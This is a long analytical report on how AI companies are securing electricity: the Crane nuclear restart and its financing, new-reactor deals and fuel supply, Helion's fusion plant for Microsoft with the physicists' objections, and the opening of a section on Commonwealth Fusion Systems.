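No commercial reactor is known to have generated power again after its owner began decommissioning it, according to the Associated Press's *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (2026). Owners are now trying to restart three such American plants: Crane, Palisades in Michigan and Duane Arnold in Iowa. Together the plants could supply 2.25 gigawatts.

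Crane was in fairly good condition for a closed plant. Workers had drained most of the major systems and cut off their power, but removed no major components. Dennis Moore, who leads the licensing work for Constellation, describes the job in *Returning the Crane Clean Energy Center to an Operating License Basis*. Engineers inspect and test each system, repair what has deteriorated, and restart programs that a closed plant doesn't need, such as operator training on a control room simulator. A 2024 inspection found nothing abnormal in the steam generators, which are expensive to replace, but the plant needs new main transformers.

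The legal problem was less familiar. When a plant closes for good, its owner certifies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that the reactor has permanently stopped operating and that its fuel has been removed. The owner keeps its license but may no longer run the reactor. NRC rules didn't forbid withdrawing these certifications, but they contained no procedure for it. Constellation has therefore asked for an exemption that would let it withdraw them, plus three license amendments to restore the plant's operating rules, emergency plan and security plan. It has a precedent in Palisades, whose owner, Holtec, requested the same exemption in September 2023 (Federal Register, 2025) and received it in July 2025.

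The grid connection nearly caused a longer delay. World Nuclear News' *Constellation seeks regulator's help for 2027 plant restart* reports that PJM, the regional grid operator, agreed that Crane could connect in 2027 but later found that some of the necessary transmission upgrades would take until 2031. Constellation also owns two old oil- and gas-fired units at Eddystone, near Philadelphia, which were due to close in 2025 but have stayed open under federal emergency orders. In June 2026 federal regulators let Constellation transfer 760 megawatts of its capacity rights at Eddystone to Crane. World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026) quotes the regulators' finding that this could "potentially" let Crane run fully before the end of 2030. The transfer gives scarce room on existing power lines to a plant that should run nearly all the time.

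| Step at Crane | Latest reported position |
|---|---|
| Staff | 500 employees by September 2025, nearly 80% of those needed |
| Permission to receive new fuel | Granted in the second quarter of 2026 |
| Transfer of capacity rights | Approved in June 2026 |
| Environmental review | Completed in September 2026 |
| Exemption and three license amendments | Awaiting approval in September 2026 |
| Emergency exercise with federal agencies | February 2027 |
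| Restart | Second half of 2027 |
| Application to run beyond April 2034 | Planned for early 2029 |

Constellation's *One Year Later* (2025) gives the staffing figure, and World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026) reports the environmental review. Constellation told World Nuclear News in September that the Crane restart was ahead of schedule. It is ahead of its original 2028 target, but the riskiest steps are still to come. Palisades, whose restart is further along, began loading fuel in August and then stopped after a fuel assembly tilted out of its upright position.

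Microsoft's contract lasts 20 years, but the plant's license expires less than seven years after the planned restart. Constellation wants to run Crane until at least 2054 and intends to apply for a license renewal in 2029, according to the NRC's *Christopher M. Crane Clean Energy Center* page. Most of the contract therefore depends on a renewal that Constellation doesn't yet have, though its chances are probably good because the NRC has often approved renewals for other reactors.

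Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that often criticizes the nuclear industry, told the Associated Press that the owners aren't spending enough on safety. He is mainly concerned that engineers designed these plants for the natural disasters of the 1970s and 1980s, while climate change is making extreme weather worse. A violent windstorm damaged Duane Arnold in 2020 and it closed two months early, which lends his concern some support. Inspections can show that Crane's equipment works as its old license requires, but not whether those requirements are strict enough. The restart mostly restores the plans that were in force when the plant closed.

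### Who pays for Crane

Industrial Info Resources' *Constellation's Deal with Google to Boost Nuclear Capacity* puts the cost of the restart at about $1.6 billion, or around $1,900 per kilowatt. That is within the range that Pandey and colleagues give for small gas turbines, and the plant needs no gas. Very few sites can offer such a low cost, because hardly any other closed American reactors are still intact.

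The federal government lent Constellation $1 billion of this in November 2025. According to the Department of Energy's *EDF Project* page, the loan is backed by Constellation's "full credit and balance sheet," so the company has to repay it even if the reactor never runs. Taxpayers would lose money only if Constellation couldn't pay. The government also lent $1.5 billion for Palisades and, in September 2026, up to $1.9 billion for Duane Arnold (*Energy Department Closes $1.9 Billion Loan to Restart Duane Arnold Nuclear Plant*, 2026).

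Microsoft has promised to buy the plant's power at an agreed price. Neither company has published the price, but Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pay Hefty Price for Three Mile Island Clean Power* (2024) gives two outside estimates, at least $100 a megawatt-hour and about $112, compared with about $60 for wind and solar. At $110, Microsoft would pay about $350 million a year more than for the same amount of wind and solar energy. That premium is only about 3% of the $10 billion to $13 billion a year that a gigawatt of AI compute rents for.

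### How a promised price helps an owner borrow

A power purchase agreement fixes the price of a plant's output for years, and the buyer usually pays only for electricity the plant delivers. The owner can show the contract to lenders, who would otherwise have to guess the price of electricity over the life of the loan.

Suppose Crane produces 7 million megawatt-hours a year and costs $45 per megawatt-hour to run, including fuel and staff. Suppose also that lenders offer 20-year loans at 6% interest and want the plant to earn $1.50 after running costs for every dollar of loan payments due that year. The running cost and loan terms are illustrative.

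| | Contract at $110 per MWh | Market price falls to $50 per MWh |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly sales | $770 million | $350 million |
| Yearly running costs | $315 million | $315 million |
| Left for lenders and the owner | $455 million | $35 million |
| Largest loan the plant could support | About $3.5 billion | About $270 million |

A careful lender would assume the figures in the right-hand column unless somebody guaranteed those in the left. The contract would let the plant borrow more than twice the cost of the restart, whereas the owner would otherwise have to find most of the money itself. Constellation's government loan is backed by the whole company, so the contract wasn't strictly needed as security. It mattered more because it made the investment worth the risk to Constellation's shareholders, who had already seen the plant lose money once.

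Repaying $1.6 billion over 20 years at 6% takes about $140 million a year, or $20 per megawatt-hour. Adding running costs brings Crane's break-even price to about $65 per megawatt-hour. If the estimate of running costs is roughly right, Microsoft is paying well above that. Part of the difference compensates Constellation for the risk that the restart fails or costs more than planned.

Delay hurts the owner most. If Crane opened a year late, Constellation would go without the $455 million while still paying interest and wages for much of its staff. Under an ordinary contract, Microsoft would owe nothing for that year, and its data centers would keep running on grid power. Depending on the market price, Microsoft could spend less or more than it would have under the contract. It would save $420 million if power cost $50 a megawatt-hour and lose $140 million if it cost $130. Some contracts also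 make a late seller pay compensation, or let the buyer leave after a certain date.

A power purchase agreement therefore removes the risk that prices will fall, but leaves the risk that the plant will be late or never work. For a reactor that ran for 45 years, this second risk is moderate. For a new design it is the main one, and lenders will want someone to share it. Several technology companies have responded by investing in reactor developers or paying some of the costs before there is any electricity to buy. (Microsoft and Google have also signed contracts for fusion plants, where the technical risk is greater still.)

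### Orders for new reactors

Amazon and Google announced their first deals for new reactors in October 2024, and Meta followed in January 2026. The headline totals add up to about 9.5 gigawatts, but the commitments the companies announced are much smaller.

| Buyer and developer | First project | Larger plan | What the buyer agreed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and X-energy | 320 MW in Washington state, in the 2030s | 5 GW by 2039 | Investment in X-energy, money for early development, and a right to buy the first project's power |
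| Google and Kairos Power | 50 MW in Tennessee, in 2030 | 500 MW by 2035 | A development agreement; the utility TVA buys the first plant's power |
| Meta and TerraPower | 690 MW from two reactors, from 2032 | Another 2.1 GW by 2035 | Funding for the first two reactors, and rights to power from six more |
| Meta and Oklo | First phase in Ohio, from 2030 | 1.2 GW by 2034 | A way to pay in advance for power, to help fund the first phase |

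Amazon's right to buy power from the Washington reactors is an option. Amazon can use it if the reactors are built and the price suits it, but the right doesn't by itself oblige the company to buy anything. Meta's rights to six further TerraPower reactors work the same way. These options cost the buyers little and give the developers something to show investors, but a bank can't rely on them as it could on a promise to pay.

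Google's first project comes closest to an ordinary sale. TVA, a federally owned utility, has agreed to buy the project's 50 megawatts, and Google can count the clean energy toward its data centers in Tennessee and Alabama. But 50 megawatts would power only about 4% of a data center with a gigawatt of servers. Meta's funding for TerraPower and Oklo commits it to more than an option would, because the developers can spend the money before their reactors work. This shifts some of the risk of failure onto Meta.

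All four developers need NRC permission, first to build and then to operate, unless they apply for both at once. In 2026 the NRC issued a construction permit for X-energy's high-temperature gas-cooled reactor, the first for a reactor of that kind in nearly 60 years (NRC, 2026). The permit is for a plant that will supply power and heat to a Dow chemical works, according to Canary Media's *Another novel nuclear project gets green light to start construction*. Amazon's project in Washington needs its own permit, though the NRC will have studied the design already.

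TerraPower received a permit in early 2026 for its first plant, in Wyoming, which is separate from the reactors planned for Meta. Kairos received one in 2024 for an earlier, smaller version of its Tennessee plant. Oklo looked furthest behind when Meta signed, because it had no permit for the Ohio site and the NRC had rejected its first application in 2022 for lack of information. Each Oklo reactor is designed to produce 75 megawatts, so 1.2 gigawatts would take 16.

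Fuel supply could delay all four companies. Ordinary reactors use uranium containing up to 5% uranium-235, the type that splits easily. The new designs need a fuel called HALEU, which contains between 5% and 20%. Russia used to be the only commercial supplier, and when TerraPower gave up on Russian fuel in 2022, it postponed its Wyoming plant by at least two years.

The American supply of HALEU is still small. A demonstration plant in Ohio run by the enrichment company Centrus can make about 900 kilograms a year. One X-energy reactor holds about 220,000 fuel balls with 7 grams of uranium in each, or 1.5 tonnes in all. Filling the four reactors planned for Amazon's first project would take the Ohio plant almost seven years, and other reactor developers are also signing up for Centrus's output. The government is paying for larger enrichment plants and has promised some of its own HALEU to Kairos,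 TerraPower and X-energy's fuel subsidiary. That may be enough for the first few reactors, but a fleet of several gigawatts by 2035 depends on enrichment plants that don't yet exist.

The 2030 dates therefore look optimistic. A developer has to get a license, secure fuel and build a first-of-a-kind plant at about the same time, and a delay in any of these delays the electricity. Crane should have been running for several years before any of these reactors supplies much power.

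### Whether the contracts add power

Many of the largest nuclear contracts are for plants that already run. According to Nuclear News, Constellation sold roughly 920 megawatts under new long-term contracts in the second quarter of 2026, of which about 890 will come from existing output and only 30 from an upgrade. Meta announced a deal with the power company Vistra alongside its orders for new reactors. The deal covers about 2,600 megawatts, of which about 430 is new.

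When a data center contracts for 890 megawatts of existing nuclear output, homes and factories have to get that much power elsewhere, most likely from gas plants, and everyone's prices may rise. Critics therefore object that such contracts only take power away from other users. But the underlying cause is the data center's demand, which would be just as large if it bought its power on the open market. The contract changes who gets a steady price and who can claim to use clean electricity.

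Constellation's chief executive, Joe Dominguez, told investors that existing plants are needed because they can supply power quickly. If every data center had to wait for a new power plant, he said, "we might as well hand over the keys to China." This is a reason to let data centers connect sooner, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a new contract with an existing plant adds no capacity to a grid that is already short at peak demand.

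Some contracts pay for electricity that wouldn't otherwise exist, and Crane is a strong example. The reactor had been closed for five years when Microsoft signed, and all of its output will add to supply. Higher electricity prices might eventually have brought it back, but Constellation would have had to risk $1.6 billion on prices staying high.

Upgrades to running plants can also add substantial capacity. Owners replace turbines and other equipment, usually during refueling shutdowns, so that a reactor can produce more electricity. Google and Constellation have a $4.3 billion deal that will add 890 megawatts this way, according to Canary Media's *Constellation and Google go in on nuclear uprates*. If the whole sum pays for equipment, that is about $4,800 per kilowatt, two and a half times the figure for Crane. Repaying it over 20 years at 6% interest would take about $52 per megawatt-hour,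 before fuel. Constellation probably would not make all of these upgrades without a buyer willing to pay more than the market price.

The claim that contracts keep old plants open longer is harder to judge, because the plants might have stayed open anyway. Constellation's Clinton plant in Illinois nearly shut in 2017, but state subsidies saved it. Meta has agreed to buy its output from June 2027, when those subsidies end. The contract may well have preserved more than 1,000 megawatts of existing capacity, although it adds only 30 megawatts of new capacity. But closing a working reactor makes little sense when electricity is scarce, so the case that contracts prevent closures has weakened as demand from data centers has grown.

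Constellation has started to offer contracts that address the objection more directly. In November 2026 it described a new kind that combines power from existing reactors with added batteries, generation or demand response (customers agreeing to use less power at peak times) (Martucci (2026), in *Constellation pursues hybrid capacity contracts alongside nuclear uprates*). A data center with such a contract could start on power from an old plant while the contract paid for new capacity to cover its demand at peak times, when the grid has the least spare capacity.

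## Helion's fusion plant for Microsoft

In 2023 Microsoft signed a contract to buy electricity from Helion, a fusion company in Everett, Washington, although nobody had ever built a fusion power plant. Helion's first plant, Orion, should supply at least 50 megawatts. Helion has yet to show that any of its machines can produce more electricity than it uses, whereas the reactor that Constellation is reopening for Microsoft at Three Mile Island ran for 45 years before it closed.

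### How fusion releases energy

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones, converting a little of their mass into energy. Most fusion research uses two heavy forms of hydrogen: deuterium, which occurs in ordinary water, and tritium, which is radioactive and very rare. Helion wants to eventually use deuterium and helium-3, a light form of helium. Cohen (2023), of the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, gives the energy of each fusion product in millions of electronvolts (MeV).

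| Fuel | Products and their energy | Total | Share carried by neutrons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deuterium and tritium | Helium-4 (3.5 MeV), neutron (14.1 MeV) | 17.6 MeV | 80% |
| Deuterium and helium-3 | Helium-4 (3.6 MeV), proton (14.7 MeV) | 18.3 MeV | None |
| Deuterium alone, first outcome | Helium-3 (0.82 MeV), neutron (2.45 MeV) | 3.3 MeV | 75% |
| Deuterium alone, second outcome | Tritium (1.01 MeV), proton (3.02 MeV) | 4.0 MeV | None |

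A single deuterium-tritium reaction releases about two million times as much energy as burning a molecule of natural gas, which yields about 9 electronvolts.

Helion chose its fuel because the main reaction produces protons and helium nuclei rather than neutrons. Protons and helium nuclei are charged, so a magnetic field can hold them, and Helion hopes to turn their energy directly into electricity. Neutrons have no charge, so they pass through the field and into the walls. A conventional fusion plant would absorb them there and use the heat to make steam for a turbine. Helion's machine would still produce some neutrons, because deuterium nuclei also fuse with each other.

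All nuclei have a positive charge and repel each other, so they fuse only when they collide at very high speed. The fuel has to be so hot that its electrons come loose from the nuclei, which turns the gas into a plasma. Deuterium and tritium react well above about 100 million degrees Celsius. Helion's *Frequently asked questions* gives 200 million to 600 million degrees for deuterium and helium-3. Physicists usually measure these temperatures in thousands of electronvolts (keV), and 1 keV is about 11.6 million degrees.

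The plasma also has to be dense enough for nuclei to meet often, and it has to keep its heat long enough for many of them to fuse. Physicists call the product of density, temperature and confinement time the triple product. *Too cheap to meter?* (2026), a study of fusion costs, gives 6 × 10²¹ keV·s/m³ as the minimum triple product for deuterium and tritium to reach ignition, the point at which fusion heats the plasma fast enough to replace all the heat it loses. Textbooks often give about half that. To reach the study's minimum at 15 keV, a plasma with 10²⁰ particles per cubic meter would have to hold its heat for four seconds, and one a thousand times denser for four milliseconds. Helion works near the dense, brief end of this range, but deuterium and helium-3 need a triple product more than ten times that of deuterium and tritium.

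### From fusion gain to net electricity

Fusion gain, or Q, is the fusion energy released divided by the energy put into the fuel. A plant with a Q above 1 may still use far more electricity than it makes. In December 2022, lasers at the National Ignition Facility in California delivered 2.05 megajoules to a target, which released 3.15 megajoules, a Q of about 1.5. The lasers drew roughly 300 megajoules from the grid to do this.

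Even an efficient plant needs a Q well above 1 if it makes electricity from heat. Suppose it uses 100 megajoules of electricity to heat the fuel, half of that reaches the fuel, and its turbine converts 40% of all the heat into electricity. With a Q of 1, the fuel would give off 100 megajoules of heat and the turbine would return only 40. The plant would need a Q of 4 to recover the 100 megajoules it used, and more than that to run its pumps and cooling and have electricity left to sell.

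Helion wants to lower this threshold by recovering most of the electricity it puts in. David Kirtley, Helion's chief executive, argues in *How to make fusion electricity without ignition* that a machine that recovers 95% of its input can produce net electricity with a Q below 1. The arithmetic is correct. The table below assumes that each pulse starts with 50 megajoules in the machine's capacitors and that 80% of the fusion energy becomes electricity.

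| Input recovered | Input lost per pulse | Fusion energy needed to break even | Fusion energy needed for 5 MJ of net electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.5 MJ | 3.1 MJ | 9.4 MJ |
| 90% | 5 MJ | 6.3 MJ | 12.5 MJ |
| 80% | 10 MJ | 12.5 MJ | 18.8 MJ |

A plant that delivered 5 megajoules per pulse at ten pulses a second would produce 50 megawatts. Its capacitors would release an average of 500 megawatts, so each percentage point of that energy the machine failed to recover would reduce the plant's output by 5 megawatts, or a tenth.

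### How Helion's machine works

The machine is a long tube surrounded by magnet coils. Capacitors, which store electricity and can release it almost instantly, power the coils. According to Helion's *Converting fusion energy into electricity*, its current prototype, Polaris, is 19 meters long and its capacitors hold more than 50 megajoules. That is about 14 kilowatt-hours, or the electricity an American home uses in half a day.

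Each pulse begins at both ends of the tube, where the machine heats gas into plasma. A current circulating in each plasma creates a magnetic field opposite to that of the coils. The field lines close on themselves inside the plasma, so each plasma becomes a ring that largely holds itself together, called a field-reversed configuration.

The coils then drive the two rings toward each other at 1 million miles an hour, or about 450 kilometers a second, according to Helion's *FAQ & technical resources*. When the rings collide in the middle and merge, much of their motion becomes heat, mostly in the nuclei rather than the electrons. Kirtley and Milroy (2023), in *Fundamental Scaling of Adiabatic Compression of Field Reversed Configuration Thermonuclear Fusion Plasmas*, put the merged plasma at about 1 keV, which is still far too cool.

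Next, the central coils squeeze the plasma with a rapidly growing magnetic field. If no heat escapes, the plasma's temperature is proportional to the field strength to the power of 0.8. A field that grew from 0.75 to 15 tesla, about the peak field at Polaris, would therefore heat the plasma from 1 keV to about 11 keV. Fusion raises the pressure further and the plasma expands, pushing its magnetic field back against the field of the coils. This induces a current that recharges the capacitors. Helion compares this to an electric car that charges its battery when it brakes. The plant would repeat the pulse many times and use power electronics to smooth the output for the grid.

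In a field-reversed configuration, the pressure of the plasma nearly equals the pressure of the magnetic field around it. Helion puts the average ratio of these pressures at 5% or less in a tokamak, the doughnut-shaped machine that most fusion programs favor. At a given temperature, fusion power per unit of volume rises with the square of this ratio and the fourth power of the field strength. Helion's claim that its plasma at 10 tesla beats a tokamak at 44 tesla follows from this formula. But the comparison covers only how fast the fuel burns, and a tokamak can hold its plasma thousands of times longer.

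Holding the plasma is the traditional weakness of this design. The ring can tip over, or spin until it becomes distorted and breaks up. *Hybrid simulations of FRC merging and compression* (2025) reports that two rings sometimes merge incompletely or bounce off each other. Helion makes its rings long because long ones are harder to tip. According to the company's *A note on FRC instabilities*, it holds the plasma for less than a millisecond in each pulse, which leaves the spinning little time to grow.

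### What Polaris has shown

Helion (2026) announced in February that its Polaris prototype had reached 150 million degrees, or about 13 keV, and produced measurable fusion from deuterium and tritium. It called both results firsts for a private company. Its previous prototype, Trenta, had reached about 100 million degrees and completed 10,000 pulses. The Polaris results show that Helion can handle tritium and that its plasmas get hotter in a bigger machine, but they don't show a useful energy gain. Government machines in Britain and the United States produced far more than detectable amounts of deuterium-tritium fusion in the 1990s but generated no electricity.

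Polaris set its record with the easier fuel. The American Nuclear Society's *Fusion roundup* notes that Helion still has to raise the temperature and show that Polaris can run reliably on deuterium and helium-3. The record temperature is also below 200 million degrees, the low end of Helion's own range for deuterium and helium-3.

Helion first said that Polaris could produce net electricity as soon as 2024. It has since changed the goal to "demonstrating electricity from fusion," which is much easier. Suppose the capacitors start with 50 megajoules and would get back 46 without fusion. If fusion raised that to 46.2, Helion could say it had made electricity from fusion, but the machine would still have used 3.8 megajoules more than it returned. Helion says on its website that the industry defines "net electricity" in different ways and that the term caused confusion. Definitions do vary, but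 the old goal was the one that mattered to a customer.

In May 2026, Helion still listed even the easier goal among its key remaining risks, along with running pulses faster, keeping the plasma confined longer and finding materials that survive. At ten pulses a second, a plant would match Trenta's 10,000 pulses in 17 minutes and run more than 300 million in a year.

Derek Sutherland of Realta Fusion reports that his company tested turning a plasma's energy directly into electricity in June 2026, on an experimental machine at the University of Wisconsin (Sutherland (2026), in *A Fusion First*). Realta captured the energy of moving charged particles, so the test is little evidence about whether Helion can recover 95% of its input through magnet coils.

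### The physicists' objections

The most serious objection concerns how long the plasma keeps its heat. Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, reports that the French plasma physicist Timothée Nicolas thinks a reactor like Polaris probably wouldn't make enough fusion energy to overcome its losses. Nicolas said Helion's assumptions seemed "wrong by orders of magnitude," but acknowledged he was on the pessimistic side about fusion in general.

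*The Challenge for Adiabatically Heated FRC Based D-He Fusion* (2026) calculates that a machine like Helion's, running on deuterium and helium-3, needs to confine its plasma for more than 10 milliseconds if its peak magnetic field is below 25 tesla. Helion says it needs between hundreds of microseconds and a few milliseconds. A stronger field would shorten the time required, but the coils would have to withstand more pressure in every pulse. At 25 tesla, the pressure would be about 2,500 atmospheres, nearly three times as much as at 15 tesla.

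Helion's published results fall far short of 10 milliseconds. In 2018 Helion reported a density of 8 × 10²² ions per cubic meter, a field of 8 tesla, and an energy confinement time of 40 microseconds, according to the *Retrospective of the ARPA-E ALPHA fusion program* (2019), a review of US government fusion grants. A field of that strength can hold such a dense plasma only up to about 2 keV, so the triple product was about a thousandth of what deuterium and tritium need for ignition. Helion has since built two larger machines and says its plasmas have lasted more than a millisecond. But a plasma that lasts a millisecond can lose most of its heat well before then.

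The same critical paper finds that most of the magnetic energy fills the space around the plasma instead of heating it. The machine loses a small share of all the energy it moves in and out, but only the energy in the plasma helps cause fusion. If a tenth of a 50-megajoule pulse heated the plasma, producing the 9.4 megajoules of fusion energy in the first row of the table above would require a Q of nearly 2, even with 95% recovery. With 80% recovery, the required Q would be almost 4. *Hybrid simulations of FRC merging and compression* projects a Q of about 2 for one simulated plasma, which would be just about enough with 95% recovery. The projection extends a trend from earlier experiments, which may not continue in a hotter and larger machine.

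Helion also relies on keeping the nuclei much hotter than the electrons, because only the nuclei fuse. Hot electrons take up part of the pressure that the magnets can hold, and they radiate energy away. According to Neuhauser, the German plasma physicist Karl Lackner found that the temperature difference probably wouldn't last in a power plant. Kirtley and Milroy report a plasma in which the nuclei were ten times as hot as the electrons. By their formula, fusion power would fall by a factor of 3.3 if the electrons became as hot as the nuclei.

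Helion replies that each pulse makes its fusion energy and recovers it before the electron and ion temperatures even out. Kirtley and Milroy calculate that the temperatures take 1 to 100 milliseconds to equalize, with the shortest times in the densest plasmas, so Helion's reply is reasonable for a pulse of less than a millisecond. But if the plasma needs more than 10 milliseconds to release enough energy, the electrons in a dense plasma will reach the ions' temperature long before then. Helion's answer to Lackner therefore works only if Helion is right about the confinement time.

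Some physicists doubt the fuel. *Science of Nuclear Fusion* (2026) concludes that nobody has yet conceived of a hot-plasma device that could produce clean fusion energy on Earth, and that fusing deuterium and helium-3 would practically require firing a beam of helium-3 into a deuterium target. Kirtley and Milroy, however, found in their model that a net gain is theoretically possible with a plasma.

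Outsiders can't easily settle these disputes, because Helion publishes less than competitors such as Commonwealth Fusion Systems. It says it values peer review but keeps some data and design details private for commercial reasons. It has published some papers, including the one by Kirtley and Milroy, and in April it gave $4 million to 20 outside institutions for work on magnets, materials and measuring equipment (Helion, 2026). These grants may improve the technology, but they don't let critics check how well Polaris holds its heat. A company has good reasons to protect its designs, but Helion could still address much of the criticism by publishing the temperature, density and energy confinement time of its best pulses.

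### Where the helium-3 would come from

Helium-3 is scarce on Earth. Even if all the fusion energy became electricity for the grid, a 50-megawatt plant running all year would use more than 2 kilograms of helium-3. Helion plans to make its own from deuterium. About half of deuterium-deuterium reactions produce helium-3 immediately, and the rest produce tritium, which slowly decays into helium-3.

In Commercial Fusion's *Takeaways from a webinar with Helion's Andrew Proffitt*, Proffitt says that only 5.5% of the stored tritium decays into helium-3 each year. To get half its helium-3 this way, a 50-megawatt plant would need to store roughly 20 kilograms of tritium, which is close to common estimates of the world's civilian supply. The plant would make only about one kilogram of tritium a year.

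Until it had built up a stock of helium-3, the plant would need about two deuterium-deuterium reactions to supply the fuel for each deuterium-helium-3 reaction. Deuterium-deuterium reactions release only a fifth as much energy, so a new plant would have to use much of its capacity to make fuel. Proffitt says that once Helion has reserves, a plant can use more helium-3 than it makes and deliver more power. This implies that full output will be hardest to reach at the first plants.

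Helion could also start with more tritium in the fuel and reduce it over time, as it plans to do in its machines generally. But neutrons carry away 80% of the energy from deuterium-tritium fusion, and Helion's coils can't recover that energy. An early Orion relying mainly on this reaction would therefore be easier to get working, but generating electricity with it would be harder.

### The Microsoft contract and the Orion plant

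Helion is building Orion in Malaga, Washington, without waiting for Polaris to meet its goals. It started work on the site in the summer of 2025 and had put up an assembly building by June 2026. That month the Washington Department of Health issued two licenses, for radioactive materials and radioactive air emissions, according to World Nuclear News' *Fusion plant clears regulatory milestone* (2026). Helion says this makes it the first company in the world with the regulatory approvals to build and operate a fusion power plant.

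The approvals came faster than those for new fission reactors. Fusion can't cause a runaway chain reaction, so since 2023 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has treated fusion machines more like particle accelerators and let many states license them. To get the licenses, Helion had to show that it has the staff, buildings and safety programs to handle radioactive material, but it did not have to show that Orion can make electricity.

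Under the contract, Orion should reach at least 50 megawatts after a one-year ramp-up, according to EconoTimes' *Helion Seeks Up to $175 Million in Federal Chip Funding* (2026). Jackie Siebens, Helion's public affairs director, told a conference in Boston that the contract requires the plant to "be connected to the grid and begin operations by the end of 2028." She didn't make clear whether it must also deliver electricity by then. When the companies announced the deal, Helion said it would owe penalties if it failed to deliver, but the amounts aren't public.

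Neuhauser reported in September that Helion had become more cautious about these dates. During 2026 it removed from its website a prediction that Orion would begin producing electricity by 2028. Helion now says on the site that the plant will "begin initial operations" that year, without defining the phrase. Siebens said that Orion would "in no universe" run at its full 50 megawatts in 2028, and full power isn't due before 2029 or 2030.

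The removal of the promise to make electricity in 2028 matters more than the admission about full power. If the plant starts up at the end of 2028 and takes a year to ramp up, it was never going to reach 50 megawatts before the end of 2029. But without the promise, Helion could connect a machine to the grid, draw power to run test pulses, and arguably have begun operations without supplying any electricity. Even 2030 looks optimistic for a commercial plant, which depends on producing net electricity. Helion expected to do that with its Polaris prototype as early as 2024 and hadn't done it two years later.

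A delay to Orion would hardly affect Microsoft's supply of AI compute. Powering and cooling a data center with one gigawatt of servers would take 24 to 30 plants like Orion. Running nonstop for a year, Orion would produce 438 gigawatt-hours, or 4% to 7% of what such a data center uses. Crane alone should supply nearly 17 times as much power as Orion. Microsoft probably signed mainly to gain an early place with a supplier that might later build much larger plants. The deal should cost Microsoft little if Orion never delivers.

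Helion has announced one larger project, a 500-megawatt plant for the steelmaker Nucor. It would be ten times the size of Orion but would supply less than half the power a one-gigawatt data center needs.

### Altman, OpenAI and the investors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is also Helion's most important backer. He invested $375 million in Helion in 2021 and now owns about a third of it, according to *USA går in med miljarder i Sam Altmans kärnfusionsbolag* (Stenlund, 2026), a Swedish report that draws on the Financial Times. Mathur reported for Reuters in June 2026 that Helion had raised $465 million at a $15.5 billion valuation, nearly three times that of January 2025. At that price, a third of the company is worth about $5 billion. Helion added $35 million to the round in September, according to *Helion funding round grows to $500M amid uncertainty* (Stiffler, 2026).

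Investors have put a total of about $1.5 billion into Helion. Restarting Crane costs a similar amount and should produce far more electricity, sooner. Investors still back Helion because they are betting on many future plants, and a small chance of cheap fusion power could justify the valuation. The valuation is therefore weak evidence that Orion will work on time.

Altman left Helion's board earlier in 2026, when Helion and OpenAI began to explore working together "at significant scale," but he kept his shares. The two companies have not announced a contract. If they sign one, Altman will run the buyer while owning part of the seller. If news of a large order from OpenAI raised Helion's value by 10%, his stake would gain about $500 million, even if Helion never delivered any electricity. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman has also backed Helion.

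OpenAI also has legitimate reasons to deal with Helion. It needs more electricity than it can easily get, and few companies promise fusion power this decade. Microsoft and Nucor signed with Helion first, which suggests that a buyer without Altman's personal stake could find the terms attractive, though Microsoft was already a large investor in OpenAI. The conflict of interest would be manageable if OpenAI's other directors negotiated the deal without him and paid only for delivered power. A large advance payment would be more worrying, because it would move money from OpenAI to a company that Altman partly owns before anyone knew whether the plant worked.

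### Federal money for power semiconductors

In October 2026 Helion and the Commerce Department signed a letter of intent for up to $175 million under the CHIPS Act, the law that subsidizes American chipmaking. Helion would add $50 million of private money. According to EconoTimes, more than $100 million would go to work in Everett and about $80 million to a project with a partner in Burlington, Vermont. The award won't be final until the two sides sign a definitive agreement.

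The money would pay for power semiconductors, which are switches for large currents rather than processors for AI. Helion's machine has to move tens of megajoules between its capacitors and coils in a fraction of a millisecond and then recover most of it. The company says only overseas manufacturers now make switches good enough for this. Kirtley told TechCrunch that halving the losses in the power electronics could double the system's output. If that applies to Orion, the electronics would lose about 100 megawatts while the plant delivers 50, since halving the loss would add another 50.

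In return, the government would get nonvoting shares amounting to about 1% of the company. Helion values them at $175 million, based on the June funding round. Taxpayers would share in any success, which they wouldn't with an ordinary grant, but they would be buying at a price that private investors set before Polaris had demonstrated electricity from fusion.

Several of Helion's investors have connections to President Trump. Thrive Capital, which led the June round, belongs to Josh Kushner, whose brother Jared is Trump's son-in-law, and Peter Thiel co-founded another investor, Mithril Capital. These connections justify a close look at the award, but they aren't evidence that politics decided it. In June the Department of Commerce (2026) awarded $250 million from the same program to another company, I-Pulse, also for power semiconductors. NIST (2026), which runs the program, reported that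 the government took a minority stake in I-Pulse. Helion's proposed award is smaller and has a similar ownership condition, so the public terms show no special favor, but they don't show how the department compared Helion with other applicants.

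## Commonwealth Fusion Systems and Google's fusion contract

In June 2025 Google also agreed to buy 200 megawatts from the first power plant of Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), a company that spun out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2018. CFS uses a more familiar kind of machine than Helion does. It is still building a demonstration machine, SPARC, in Devens, Massachusetts. The power plant, ARC, should open in Virginia in the early 2030s.

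### Why stronger magnets allow a smaller machine

Both machines are tokamaks, which hold plasma in a ring-shaped vessel. Charged particles spiral along magnetic field lines, so large coils around the ring create a field that keeps them circling. That field is stronger near the hole in the middle than at the outer edge, so on its own it would let the plasma drift outward. A tokamak therefore also drives a current of millions of amps through the plasma, which twists the field lines and cancels the drift. The central solenoid, a magnet in the hole, induces this current by changing its own field. The field can't keep changing in the same direction forever, so the machine runs in pulses.

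Governments have built more than 150 tokamaks since the 1960s, but none has reached a fusion gain (Q) of 1, according to *‘It’ll take more’: CFS nets another $1B to chase nuclear fusion dream* (Kaufman). *Overview of the SPARC tokamak* (Creely, Greenwald et al., 2020) argues that without new physics, designers can raise the gain only with a bigger machine or a stronger magnetic field. The superconductors available to the designers of ITER, the international tokamak under construction in France, worked up to about 13 tesla at the coil, which limited the field in the middle of the plasma to 5 or 6 tesla. ITER therefore needed a radius of about 6 meters to reach a Q of 10.

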